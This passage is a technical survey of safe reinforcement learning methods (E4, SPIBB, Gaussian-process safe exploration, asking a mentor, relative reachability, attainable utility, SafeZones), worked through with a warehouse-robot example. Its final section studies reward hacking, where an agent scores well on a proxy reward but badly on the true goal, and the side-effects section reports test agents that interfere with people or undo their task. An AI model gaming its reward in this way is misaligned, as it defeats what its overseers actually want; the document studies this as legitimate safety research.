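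An accurate count is not necessarily useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether it will, but this permanently switches off a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows how the display works, so watching it teaches nothing. The pseudo-count for each of the four possible observations is exactly the number of past occurrences plus one. Yet over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection and keeps the display on. Over 400 steps, inspecting earns a total bonus of about 40, while keeping the display on can earn about 68.

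A safety guarantee needs a count that never exceeds the number of relevant visits, even if the count is inaccurate. If a robot may enter an area after 100 visits with few falls, a count that is too low delays entry, while one that is too high allows it too early. The error may go unnoticed until the robot falls. A counter that always returned zero would meet the requirement, but the robot could never enter. A counter that was ten times too high everywhere could guide exploration well once β was tuned, but it would let the robot enter the area after ten visits.

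## Safety guarantees that require a minimum number of visits

Letting the robot into an area after 100 visits with few falls is a rule of thumb, but two published methods have proven guarantees based on this kind of threshold. E4 lets an agent explore while keeping its expected safety cost within a limit. SPIBB lets an agent change an existing policy without making it much worse. Both proofs assume a finite number of states and require far more visits than any robot could make.

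### Exploring with a way back

Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, consider an agent that receives a safety cost as well as a reward at each step. Its expected discounted cost must stay at or below a budget d both during and after learning. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there at least m times, similar to how Strehl and Littman's pairs become known after enough visits. The agent can then plan there with a learned model.

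From a known state, the agent checks whether a policy that stays within the known states is already nearly optimal, and follows it if so. If not, the agent follows a policy within the budget that has at least a minimum chance of reaching an unknown state in a fixed number of steps. Bossens and Bishop prove that such a policy exists in this case. In both cases, the agent plans with a slightly smaller budget to allow for errors in the model.

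In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. It cannot rely on its estimates, so it assumes that every step costs the maximum, c_max, and that transitions are as bad as its information allows. It turns back as soon as

cost so far + γᵗ · (worst-case cost of escaping after one more step) ≥ d′ − c_max,

where t is the number of steps since it left the known states and d′ is the budget for this excursion. The agent then returns to the known states as quickly as it can and spends some time there at low cost before it sets out again.

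In one of the paper's examples, the overall budget is 25, each step costs at most 1, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps on average. After some costly steps among known states, its excursion budget is 17.5. This covers 21 steps at maximum cost, so the agent can wander for at least 18 steps and still have three left to return.

This calculation needs an upper limit on the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are furthest apart. If the robot can't get back up the stairs, the warehouse has an infinite diameter and the theorem does not apply. A crew that carries the robot back up would make the diameter finite, but the steps spent waiting for them count toward it.

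The budget also limits only the average cost. Bossens and Bishop regard a single run that exceeds it as dangerous but usually not catastrophic. They suggest lowering the budget by three standard deviations of the cost if individual runs matter. This keeps overruns to about one run in a thousand if the costs follow a bell curve, and to at most one in ten if their distribution is unknown.

Guarantees based on visit counts do not protect the agent in states it has never entered. Bossens and Bishop point out that a range of possible transitions estimated from few or no visits is too wide to guarantee safety, so the range has to come from prior knowledge. In their grid example, an expert tells the agent that each action moves it one square and fails at most 10 per cent of the time.

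Finer cells also weaken the guarantee directly. The probability that the cost exceeds the budget is at most U·A·δ_ψ + δ, where U is the number of unknown states, A the number of actions, δ_ψ the chance that the assumed range of transitions is wrong for one state-action pair, and δ the chance of other errors. With 12,800 unknown cells, four actions and δ_ψ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.05. Halving the cell width in both position coordinates raises it to 0.2.

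### The fourth power

For practical use, Bossens and Bishop give the threshold as

m = ½ · A · ln(2/δ) · M² · 144² · (S·T·G/ε)⁴.

S is the number of states, T the number of steps the agent plans ahead, G the largest possible discounted total of reward or cost, and ε the error tolerance. M is the largest reward or cost per step, or 1, whichever is larger.

Halving the cell width in two dimensions multiplies S by 4 and therefore m by 256. Each cell also receives about a quarter as many visits.

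Suppose there are four actions, discounted totals never exceed 1, γ is 0.95, the tolerance is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The agent then plans 47 steps ahead. With 25 states, it must try each action about 3 × 10²¹ times in each state. With the robot's 12,800 cells, the number is about 2 × 10³².

Bossens and Bishop conclude that E4 suits small state spaces, but by this formula even 25 states are too many. They suggest several ways to reduce the threshold, such as starting with a large tolerance and tightening it later. Doubling the tolerance divides m by at least 16. A different inequality, which uses the variance of rewards and costs, reduces m by a factor of 24 in one of their examples. These reductions are small compared with 10²¹. The paper reports no experiments, so it contributes the logic of exploring with an escape route rather than a threshold that an engineer could use.

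### Keeping the old policy where data is thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses offline learning from a fixed log. It assumes that the log comes from an existing policy, the baseline, and that the agent can look up the baseline's action probabilities. SPIBB restricts the policy itself, whereas the quantised-code method for offline learning subtracts a penalty for rare actions.

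The method counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. For pairs with fewer than N visits, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N visits. The agent then recalculates all values for the new policy and reassigns the probability again, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

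Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions, two of them rare. In the variant shown in the last column, the new policy may give a rare action less probability than the baseline did, but not more.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
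| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too little data, so neither version raises the action's probability. The variant drops action 1 because that action looks bad. It did better in most experiments, but the safety proof does not cover it. An estimate from few visits can be too low as well as too high, so action 1 may be a good action.

### Millions of visits in theory and twenty in practice

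To guarantee that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability 1 − δ, Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result by Petrik and colleagues. It is sufficient for every pair to have at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ )

visits, where V is the largest possible size of the return. With V = 1, ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and four actions, the fraction in front of the logarithm is 320,000. For 25 states, the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. For the robot's 12,800 cells, the logarithm is 8,887 and N is about 2.8 billion per pair. The robot would have to take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ steps to reach that threshold everywhere, which would take 460,000 years at ten steps a second.

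SPIBB copies the baseline at state-action pairs below the visit threshold, so not every pair has to reach it. But Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) calculate in *More for Less* that SPIBB's own guarantee needs four times as many visits at the pairs where the policy changes. The estimated improvement over the baseline can offset some of this, but nobody knows how large it is before running the algorithm.

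The thresholds in the experiments were mostly between 5 and 20. One test used a grid of 25 squares in which the agent moves as intended 75 per cent of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times with newly generated logs and averaged the scores from the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary offline learning often did worse than the baseline on this measure, even with large logs, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice and the agent acted on lucky results. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline, except for small losses with low thresholds and very small logs.

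These results do not confirm the theorem. With 25 states and a threshold of 20, SPIBB's formula guarantees only that the new policy is at most 128 worse than the baseline, before subtracting the estimated improvement. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could be more than 2 worse. The formula is this cautious because it must hold in every possible environment and for all pairs at once. It also allows for estimation errors that all point the same way at every step, which produces the factor 1/(1 − γ)², here 400. The experiments show that much smaller thresholds than the theorem calls for work in the environments tested. Wienhöft and colleagues observe that users of these methods usually tune the threshold.

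Part of the caution comes from the term 2^S. For each action, the proof has to bound the error in the probability of every set of next states, and S states form 2^S sets. The proof therefore allows for an action that could lead to any state, although a robot can reach only a few neighbouring cells in one step.

Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by rewriting the problem so that every action has at most two outcomes. If an action can lead to cells A, B or C, the rewritten action leads either to A or to an auxiliary state, which then leads to B or C. This changes neither the probabilities nor the value of any policy. The rewriting takes place only in the proof, so the guarantee improves while the algorithm and its policy stay the same. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to it.

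The table compares the thresholds for the same settings. The calculation for the third row (the two-outcome version) replaces 2^S with 2² and S with S²·A, which is the limit on the number of states after the rewriting.

| Visits required per pair | 25 states | 12,800 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair must reach the threshold | 8.2 million | 2.8 billion |
| SPIBB, original bound | 33 million | 11 billion |
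| SPIBB, two outcomes per action | 18 million | 34 million |
| E4 | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³² |

For the warehouse, the 2023 bound is over 300 times lower than the original. Halving the cell width in two dimensions now adds only about 3.5 million visits per pair. The required 34 million visits are still 340 times the length of the robot's entire log. Most of that requirement comes from the tolerance and the discount factor, so better cells can reduce it only slightly.

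Another approach is to allow small changes where there is a little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with an error budget for each state. Moving probability to or from an action uses up budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, which shrinks like 1/√n with its visit count n. One of the paper's two guarantees also avoids the 2^S term, provided that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline in every state under the baseline's estimated action values.

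With the same tolerance of 0.1 and 12,800 cells, this guarantee lets the robot move 0.5 per cent of its probability between two actions that have 100 visits each, and 4.6 per cent if they have 10,000 each. A complete switch from one action to the other still takes about 4.7 million visits to each, but the robot can make smaller changes before then.

### Splits that leave nothing known

If the cells are too fine, both methods stop being useful before they become unsafe. The robot's log has 100,000 steps for 51,200 pairs of cell and action, or about two visits per pair. If each visit were equally likely to fall on any pair, only about two pairs would have ten or more visits. SPIBB with a threshold of ten would then return the old policy almost unchanged. With raw camera images as states, it would return an exact copy of the old policy.

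When SPIBB returns a copy of the baseline, the guarantee holds trivially because the copy is as good as the baseline. Someone could then report a "provably safe improvement" without checking how much of the policy changed, so the share of decisions that SPIBB was free to change is worth reporting along with the score.

E4 needs a set of known states to start from, such as the area around the charging dock. If the cells were too fine, the robot would make short excursions from there and return each time, but no new cell would ever reach m visits. If the states were exact real values, which almost never repeat, the robot could not make the excursions at all, because it would have no reliable way back to a known state.

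### Reaching the threshold from the safe side

Wrong merges are worse because the merged count can meet the threshold even when some of the merged states have few or no visits. Suppose a 0.5 m cell borders the stairwell, and a dangerous strip takes up 40 per cent of it. The rest is safe floor, and the baseline policy keeps out of the strip. After 20 trips through the safe part, the pair "this cell, drive on" has 20 visits and no falls, so SPIBB may choose that action anywhere in the cell, including in the strip.

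The robot now takes a shorter route along the edge. Of its steps in this cell, 40 per cent are inside the strip, where it falls on one step in ten. The risk of a fall is therefore 0.04 per step in the cell, although the risk estimated from the log is zero. Over 50 steps in the cell, the chance of at least one fall is 87 per cent.

Raising the threshold does not help, since even 8.2 million visits to the safe part provide no data about the strip. Twenty visits would almost certainly include some in the strip if they were spread evenly over the cell. But a good baseline avoids danger, so its visits are least evenly spread in cells that are partly dangerous, where even coverage matters most.

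The theorem does not apply here because it treats the cell as a single state, in which an action always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state, but these probabilities vary within the cell. Laroche and colleagues' proof gives a rough idea of how much variation the guarantee could tolerate. If the next-state probabilities are off by a total of η, the bound on the loss grows by 4ηV/(1 − γ). A fall probability of 0.1 instead of 0 gives η = 0.2 and adds 16 to the bound, although the loss itself cannot exceed 2. To keep the increase below 0.1, fall probabilities within a cell could differ by no more than about 1 in 1,600.

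In E4, the same merge removes the protection. While the cell is unknown, the robot assumes the maximum cost at every step and keeps a way back. Once the cell counts as known, the robot plans with the average cost from the safe part of the cell.

A boundary 0.2 m from the stairwell solves the problem in this example. The strip then has its own counter, which stays at zero as long as the baseline keeps out, so SPIBB copies the baseline there. SPIBB should use the baseline's probabilities for the robot's exact state, not its average behaviour in the cell. If one cell covered both the safe floor and the strip, and the baseline often turned right on the safe floor but never in the strip, an averaged copy would sometimes turn right in the strip.

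### A helicopter with a distance-based count

Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB with continuous states. A simulated helicopter must fly from one corner of a square field to the opposite one. Its state consists of two position coordinates between 0 and 1 and two velocities between −1 and 1, and it chooses among nine combinations of thrust. Random noise affects both position and velocity. The flight ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter goes too fast. It also ends when the helicopter leaves the field, with a reward between −1 and 10 that depends on how close it is to the target corner.

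A deep Q-network, SPIBB-DQN, replaces the table of values, and a pseudo-count replaces the visit count. Each logged step with the same action adds

max(0, 1 − distance)

to the pseudo-count, where the distance is between the logged state and the current one. The baseline was a network whose training stopped early, with some randomness added to its choices.

For each threshold and log size (10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 steps), the network was trained 15 times on each of 20 logs, giving 300 runs. Without a threshold, the network did worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10 per cent of runs had the lowest possible score. Every threshold of 1 or more improved the average over the baseline, and thresholds of 8 or more also improved the worst 10 per cent of runs.

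This is good evidence that being cautious where data is sparse makes offline learning more reliable. The 300 runs provide weaker evidence about rare failures than 300 independent runs would, because some of them share a log. The worst 30 runs could all come from two or three unlucky logs.

The guarantee in Laroche and colleagues' Theorem 2 does not apply to continuous states, because it assumes a finite number of states and actual visit counts. Its formula for the minimum number of visits gives an infinite value when the state set S is infinite. Theorem 3, which shows that learning the values without a model leads to the same result as the original method, is also limited to finite problems.

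Many distant visits can add up to a pseudo-count of 8, so it is not equivalent to eight visits to the state itself. About 65 per cent of all possible states lie within a distance of 1 of the central state, so the count combines visits from much of the space.

The coarse count does little harm in this task because the same thrust changes the helicopter's speed in the same way wherever it is. Sharp differences occur only at the edges of the field and at the speed limit. Laroche and colleagues say they chose a task where a distance-based count makes sense. A warehouse with a stairwell is a different kind of task, so the threshold of 8 from the helicopter experiment would be no guide there.

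### Smoothness in place of visits

If danger changes gradually from place to place, one measurement can also show that nearby states are safe, including ones the agent has never visited. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause used this idea in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe and adds a state only if the measurements so far imply that it is safe and the agent can get there and back without leaving safe states.

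Suppose wheel slip must stay below 0.5 and changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the robot measures a slip of 0.3, every point within 0.4 m is safe, because the slip can rise by at most 0.2 over that distance. If every measurement were 0.3, a regular grid of 324 measurements would be enough to show that the whole floor is safe, whereas a visit threshold would require many visits to every cell.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the danger at each point and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. A state joins the safe set only if its predicted danger is low enough and the robot can both reach it and return from it without skidding out of the safe states. The theory covers a finite state space. For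 continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues use a relaxed version, which they tested in simulation and on a robot arm.

The low number of measurements depends on strong assumptions. The limit on how fast danger changes must be correct, the robot must observe its full state, and it must start in a set of states where it can always remain safe. Shinde and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the probabilities of its movements in advance. E4 and SPIBB need so many visits largely because they must learn those probabilities.

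At the edge of a stairwell, danger increases faster than the assumed limit allows. Suppose the robot measures the drop beneath its wheels, which must stay below 2 cm, and the engineer assumes that floor height changes by at most 10 cm per metre. A reading of 0 then certifies everything within 0.2 m as safe. If the robot takes that reading 0.1 m from the edge, the certified area extends 0.1 m over the stairs. The smoothness assumption can hold here only for a quantity that changes gradually towards the edge, such as a sensor's measurement of the distance to it.

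### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act on its own or ask a mentor at each step. The goal is to keep the total chance of an irreversible mistake low while asking as rarely as possible. States can be continuous. Instead of a visit count, the agent relies on the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a nearby one, with the loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between them.

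The simplest rule would be for the robot to ask whenever it has not already asked from a state within a set distance of its current one. With a distance of 0.1 m, the robot would ask at most about 12,000 questions about its position on the floor, however long it worked. As with cells, this number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Plaut and colleagues show that similarity alone is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help on a fixed share of steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the standard online setting, there is an algorithm that asks on a share of steps that approaches zero as the run gets longer. The difference between the algorithm's and the mentor's chances of completing the run without a catastrophe also approaches zero.

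The mentor must also answer in time. A robot driving towards the stairs could reach them before the answer comes, so it has to stop before it asks. Stopping must therefore be safe everywhere, even where no visits have confirmed that it is.

### Counting hypotheses instead of states

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in learning theory for AI alignment, has commented that bounds for such agents can scale with the number of hypotheses about the environment instead of the number of states. For example, suppose the engineer doesn't know where the stairwell begins but can list 1,000 possible positions for its edge, one of which is correct. The robot acts only if the action is safe under every position still on the list, and otherwise asks. If the action is safe under some of these positions and unsafe under others, the answer rules out at least one position, so the robot asks at most 999 such questions.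 This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, so the states could be real-valued vectors.

When outcomes are random, a single observation may not rule out any hypothesis, and the number of observations needed typically grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The natural logarithm of 1,000 hypotheses is only 6.9. But if each of the robot's 12,800 cells could be safe or dangerous independently of the others, there would be 2^12,800 hypotheses, and the logarithm would be 8,872. That same 8,872 makes up almost all of the logarithm in SPIBB's original formula, where it comes from the number of possible sets of next states. Counting hypotheses therefore helps only if the engineer knows enough to keep the list short.

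Kosoy's analysis in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where an agent can hand individual decisions to an adviser, assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. It also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If a robot's hypotheses cover only where a stairwell's edge might be, and the actual danger is a wet floor, they may all imply that driving on is safe, and the robot will not ask the adviser.

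## Safety measures that sum over visited or reachable states

E4 and SPIBB need a minimum number of visits to each cell. Other definitions of safety set no minimum but add something up over states, such as the time an agent spends in a dangerous area or the places it can still reach. Whether these definitions work when states are continuous depends largely on whether dividing the same world into smaller cells changes the total.

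| Measure | What it adds up | Which states count as the same | Problem with continuous states | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region limit | Expected steps in a hazardous region | All states in the region | The standard solution method needs finitely many states | Learn a cost limit for each state |
| Safe return | Chance of getting home when recalled | Identical home states | An exact point is almost impossible to reach | Make home a region |
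| Relative reachability | Loss of access, averaged over states | States in one cell | The score depends on the number of cells | Give regions fixed weights |
| Attainable utility | Changes in the value of chosen goals | States with equal values for those goals | It misses harm that leaves those values unchanged | Test the goals on known hazards |
| Small set containing most runs | Number of states in the set | States in one cell | No finite set of points contains a moving robot's run | Measure area instead |
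| Occupancy-based reward hacking | Reward times occupancy | Identical state-action pairs | Two logs share almost no pairs | Train a classifier to compare them |
| Training-compatible goals | Goals that fit the behaviour in visited states | Identical states | Almost every state is new | Define "visited" by region or feature |
| Unprecedented events | First occurrences of an event | Histories that fit one description | Very specific events are always new | Limit the list of events |

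### Time in a hazardous region

The simplest of these measures limits how often an agent may be in a region that someone has marked as hazardous. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as

E[ number of steps spent in H ] ≤ d₀,

where H is the hazardous region and the average is over runs of the policy. They have in mind systems that can tolerate only a fixed number of such visits. For the warehouse robot, H could be the strip beside the stairwell, and d₀ could be two steps per run.

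This limit works in a continuous space because a region can have positive probability even though each point in it has probability zero. Dividing the strip into a thousand cells doesn't change the total, since the visits to the cells add up to the visits to the strip. The region does need some width, because a moving robot would almost never be exactly on a line, such as the edge of the stairwell, at any logged step.

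An engineer may prefer to limit the chance that the agent ever enters H. Chow and colleagues do this by adding one bit to the state. The bit is 1 until the agent has been in H and 0 afterwards, and a visit counts only while the bit is 1. The chance of entering can't exceed the expected number of visits, so a limit on expected visits also limits the chance, though often far more strictly than necessary. If the robot enters the strip in one run out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps, the chance is 0.01 but the expected number of visits is 0.5.

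Finding a good policy within the limit is harder. One standard method solves a linear program that has one unknown for the occupancy of each state-action pair. With 12,800 cells and four actions there are 51,200 unknowns, and with exact states there would be infinitely many. Chow and colleagues instead use a Lyapunov function L, which gives each state an upper limit on the expected number of hazardous steps still to come. L must be at most d₀ at the start, and in every state s it must satisfy

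(1 if s is in H, otherwise 0) + expected L at the next state ≤ L(s).

A policy that meets this condition everywhere also meets the limit for the whole run. Constructing L starts with a policy that already meets the limit. A neural network can approximate L from images, and Chow and colleagues report safe learning in a grid world where the agent received an image of the whole map.

With a network, the condition holds only approximately. If the left side exceeds L(s) by up to 0.001 at each step, the expected number of visits in a run of 1,000 steps can be one above the limit. A faulty detector is a bigger risk. If the program that recognises the strip in camera images fails when the robot faces away from the stairs, a policy trained to keep detected visits low may learn to reverse into the strip.

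### Why a list of safe states is not enough

Listing the safe states and forbidding all others doesn't always work, because a state may be neither safe nor unsafe in itself. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a counterexample with two policies that take the same first action and later pass through the same state. One alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating a third action until it ends up, with certainty, in a state it can't leave. Safety here depends on the number of visits, which depends on the policy.

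The same thing can happen in the warehouse if each crossing of a wet patch has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the robot stuck for good. The robot has a 99 per cent chance of surviving one crossing, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100. At a safety level of 0.8, a policy may cross 22 times but not 23. Smaller cells would not help, because the limit applies to the number of crossings and not to any part of the patch.

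Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level δ if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, a return policy can get it home with probability at least δ. In a continuous space, "home" has to be a region, such as a charging dock with a tolerance of a few centimetres. If home were one exact position and heading, any noise in the robot's movements would make the chance of returning zero, so no policy would be safe.

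Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute, and they used it on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. The warehouse has more cells than that when cells also distinguish heading and speed.

They also show that planning with average transition probabilities can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a gate on the way home is either permanently locked or permanently open, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to open the gate has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The real probability is 50 per cent, however often the robot tries. Merging states that should be kept separate causes the same error. If one cell covers positions in front of a locked gate and an open one, its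 counts describe a gate that opens half the time.

### Relative reachability

A robot can also do damage outside the regions anyone thought to mark. For example, it might push a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures such side effects by how much harder they make it to reach other states.

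The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ under the policy that maximises it, where N is the number of steps to y. With γ = 1, it is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where the sum runs over all |S| states. This is the average loss of reachability. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus β · d.

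If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If b is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for. In another test, it earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted from doing nothing on the last step only. They project both states forward to catch delayed effects.

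In their box test, this measure led the agent to take a longer route that left the box retrievable. An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed with every baseline because any push was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty. These experiments used small grids and a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β separately for each test, using a performance score that the agent could not see. The results therefore show that a good β exists, but not that an engineer could find it in advance.

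The formula's result depends on how someone divides the world into states. Suppose there are 100 states, and an action permanently cuts off 50 that were certain to be reachable before. With γ = 1, the action scores 50/100 = 0.5. Dividing the other 50 states into 200 finer cells, which remain reachable, gives 250 states, and the action scores 50/250 = 0.2. Dividing the 50 lost states into 200 instead gives a score of 200/250 = 0.8. With β = 10, the penalties are 5, 2 and 8, so a shortcut worth 3 points is attractive only in the second case, even though the action and its consequences are the same in all three.

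The formula fails with exact continuous states. There are infinitely many of them, and a robot with any noise in its movements has zero probability of reaching a particular one. The reachability of every other state is therefore zero, and so is every loss. With a grid, the computation becomes infeasible long before the cells are small enough to approximate exact states. The robot's 12,800 cells already form 164 million ordered pairs, and halving the cell width in both position coordinates multiplies that number by 16.

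Krakovna and colleagues suggest using representative states and weighting each state. Weights can fix the splitting problem if the designer assigns them to regions before dividing those regions. If the 50 lost states have a total weight of 0.5, the action scores 0.5 however finely someone divides the rest. In a continuous space, the sum becomes a weighted average of the chance of getting close to each point, and the designer must also choose what distance counts as close.

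Most of the judgement about what matters then goes into choosing the weights. If they are proportional to floor area, losing access to the whole 0.2 m strip scores only 0.02. Weighting all states equally can give scores that are just as odd. Suppose the state records whether each of ten vases is intact, and the agent can break any of them. Breaking one vase cuts off every state in which that vase is intact, which is half of all states, so it scores 0.5. Breaking a second cuts off half of the remaining states and scores 0.25. Breaking the tenth scores about 0.001, although that vase was worth as much as the others.

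Function approximation adds another bias. Suppose a network's estimates of R(b; x) and R(s; x) have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a harmless action, the difference between the estimates is positive half the time, and the formula counts negative differences as zero. The action therefore scores about 0.06 on average, three times the score for losing the strip. Doing nothing leaves s equal to b and scores exactly zero, so the errors alone favor doing nothing.

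The opposite can happen where there is no data. In the grid experiments, the program treated a state as unreachable until its data included a way to get there, so the agent received no penalty for cutting off an area it had never discovered.

### One learned goal instead of all states

Attainable utility preservation replaces the sum over states with an average over a few auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those goals compared with doing nothing:

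penalty = (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |,

where Qᵢ is the action value for goal i, n is the number of goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer chooses n, so dividing states more finely does not change the formula.

Wainwright and Eckersley wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that such measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments with large, changing state spaces. Their test environment, SafeLife, is a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells, and its side effects are the changes it causes to green cells, which do not affect its reward.

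Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent took 100,000 random steps, and they trained an autoencoder to compress each resulting image into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They learned the action values for this reward over a million steps, then trained the agent with the penalty for about four million. For comparison, they trained an agent without the penalty using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

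| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with cells appearing at random | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | About the same |

It is surprising that one number per image works, because the encoder must give many different screens the same value. Turner and colleagues suspect that most goals suffer from the same kinds of damage. In the warehouse, even if the encoder's number measured only brightness, a robot that fell down the stairs could no longer drive to brightly lit places, so its action values would change. A robot that scraped a shelf could still reach all those places, so that damage would not be penalised.

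Longer vectors mostly led to more side effects, apparently because the action values were harder to learn, and adding goals did not improve results as it had in earlier, smaller tests. A random projection of the image, which needs no training, cut side effects by 48 per cent on the task with randomly appearing cells but did little on the others. The agent stopped moving when λ was too large.

Two details of the experiments make the results weaker evidence for use in a real warehouse. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state also prevented more damage on two of the four tasks, though its agent earned less reward. This penalty worked on those two tasks because little in them changed by itself. When new cells appeared at random,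 its agent usually earned no reward.

The penalty also can't protect anything during the first 1.1 million steps, because the agent has not learned the action values yet. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would need another safeguard during that time.

### Small sets that contain most runs

An alternative to penalising changes is to identify the states a policy normally visits and raise an alarm when it enters any other state. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) look for a small set of states that most runs never leave. The escape probability of a set is the probability that a run includes at least one state outside it. They call a set with few states and a low escape probability a SafeZone.

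Choosing the most visited states can work badly, because a run escapes the set if it visits a single state that was left out. If the robot is inside the set on 99.9 per cent of steps and each step is independent, a run of 300 steps has a 26 per cent chance of escaping. In one grid experiment, a simple greedy method chose 60 states that were not connected, and no run stayed inside them.

Finding the smallest set for a given escape probability is NP-hard, even for runs of two steps. The algorithm by Cohen and colleagues samples runs and accepts one that would add m new states with probability 1/m, so it is more likely to accept runs that add few. It stops when the estimated escape probability is slightly above twice the target. They prove that repeating this a number of times and keeping the smallest set gives, with high probability, a set little more than twice the smallest possible size.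 On a grid of 900 squares, a set of 250 contained more than 80 per cent of runs.

With exact continuous states, almost every state in a new run is new, so the algorithm would never stop. Grouping states into cells fixes this, but the number of cells is a poor measure of the set's size, and area is a better one. Dividing every cell into four roughly quadruples the number of cells in the set and increases the number of runs the algorithm needs, even though the set may cover the same area of floor.

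The escape probability does not have this problem because it depends only on the region as a whole. Under the bound that Strehl and Littman use for average rewards, 738 fresh runs are enough to estimate it within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. This number is the same whether the region is ten cells, ten million cells or a smooth shape drawn by hand. A neural network can also define the region, as long as the engineer freezes the network before collecting the test runs.

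The name SafeZone is misleading because the set contains the states the policy usually visits, whether or not they are safe. If the robot drives through the strip on most runs, the strip belongs in the set. The set applies to only one policy, so a new delivery route requires a new set. It is mainly useful for detecting unusual behaviour, and someone still has to judge whether the usual behaviour is safe.

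### Reward hacking and occupancy

A policy can also go wrong because its reward is only a proxy, or rough substitute, for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the agent does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on discounted visit counts, which are occupancies without the factor 1 − γ. A policy's return is the reward for each state-action pair times its visit count, summed over all pairs.

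Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards it only for the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the two rooms.

Their main theorem is that hackability is almost unavoidable if the agent can choose among all stochastic policies. A pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one rates every policy the same. This is because return is linear in the visit counts, and small changes to a policy can shift those counts in every direction the environment allows. Unless one of the two conditions holds, some shift raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

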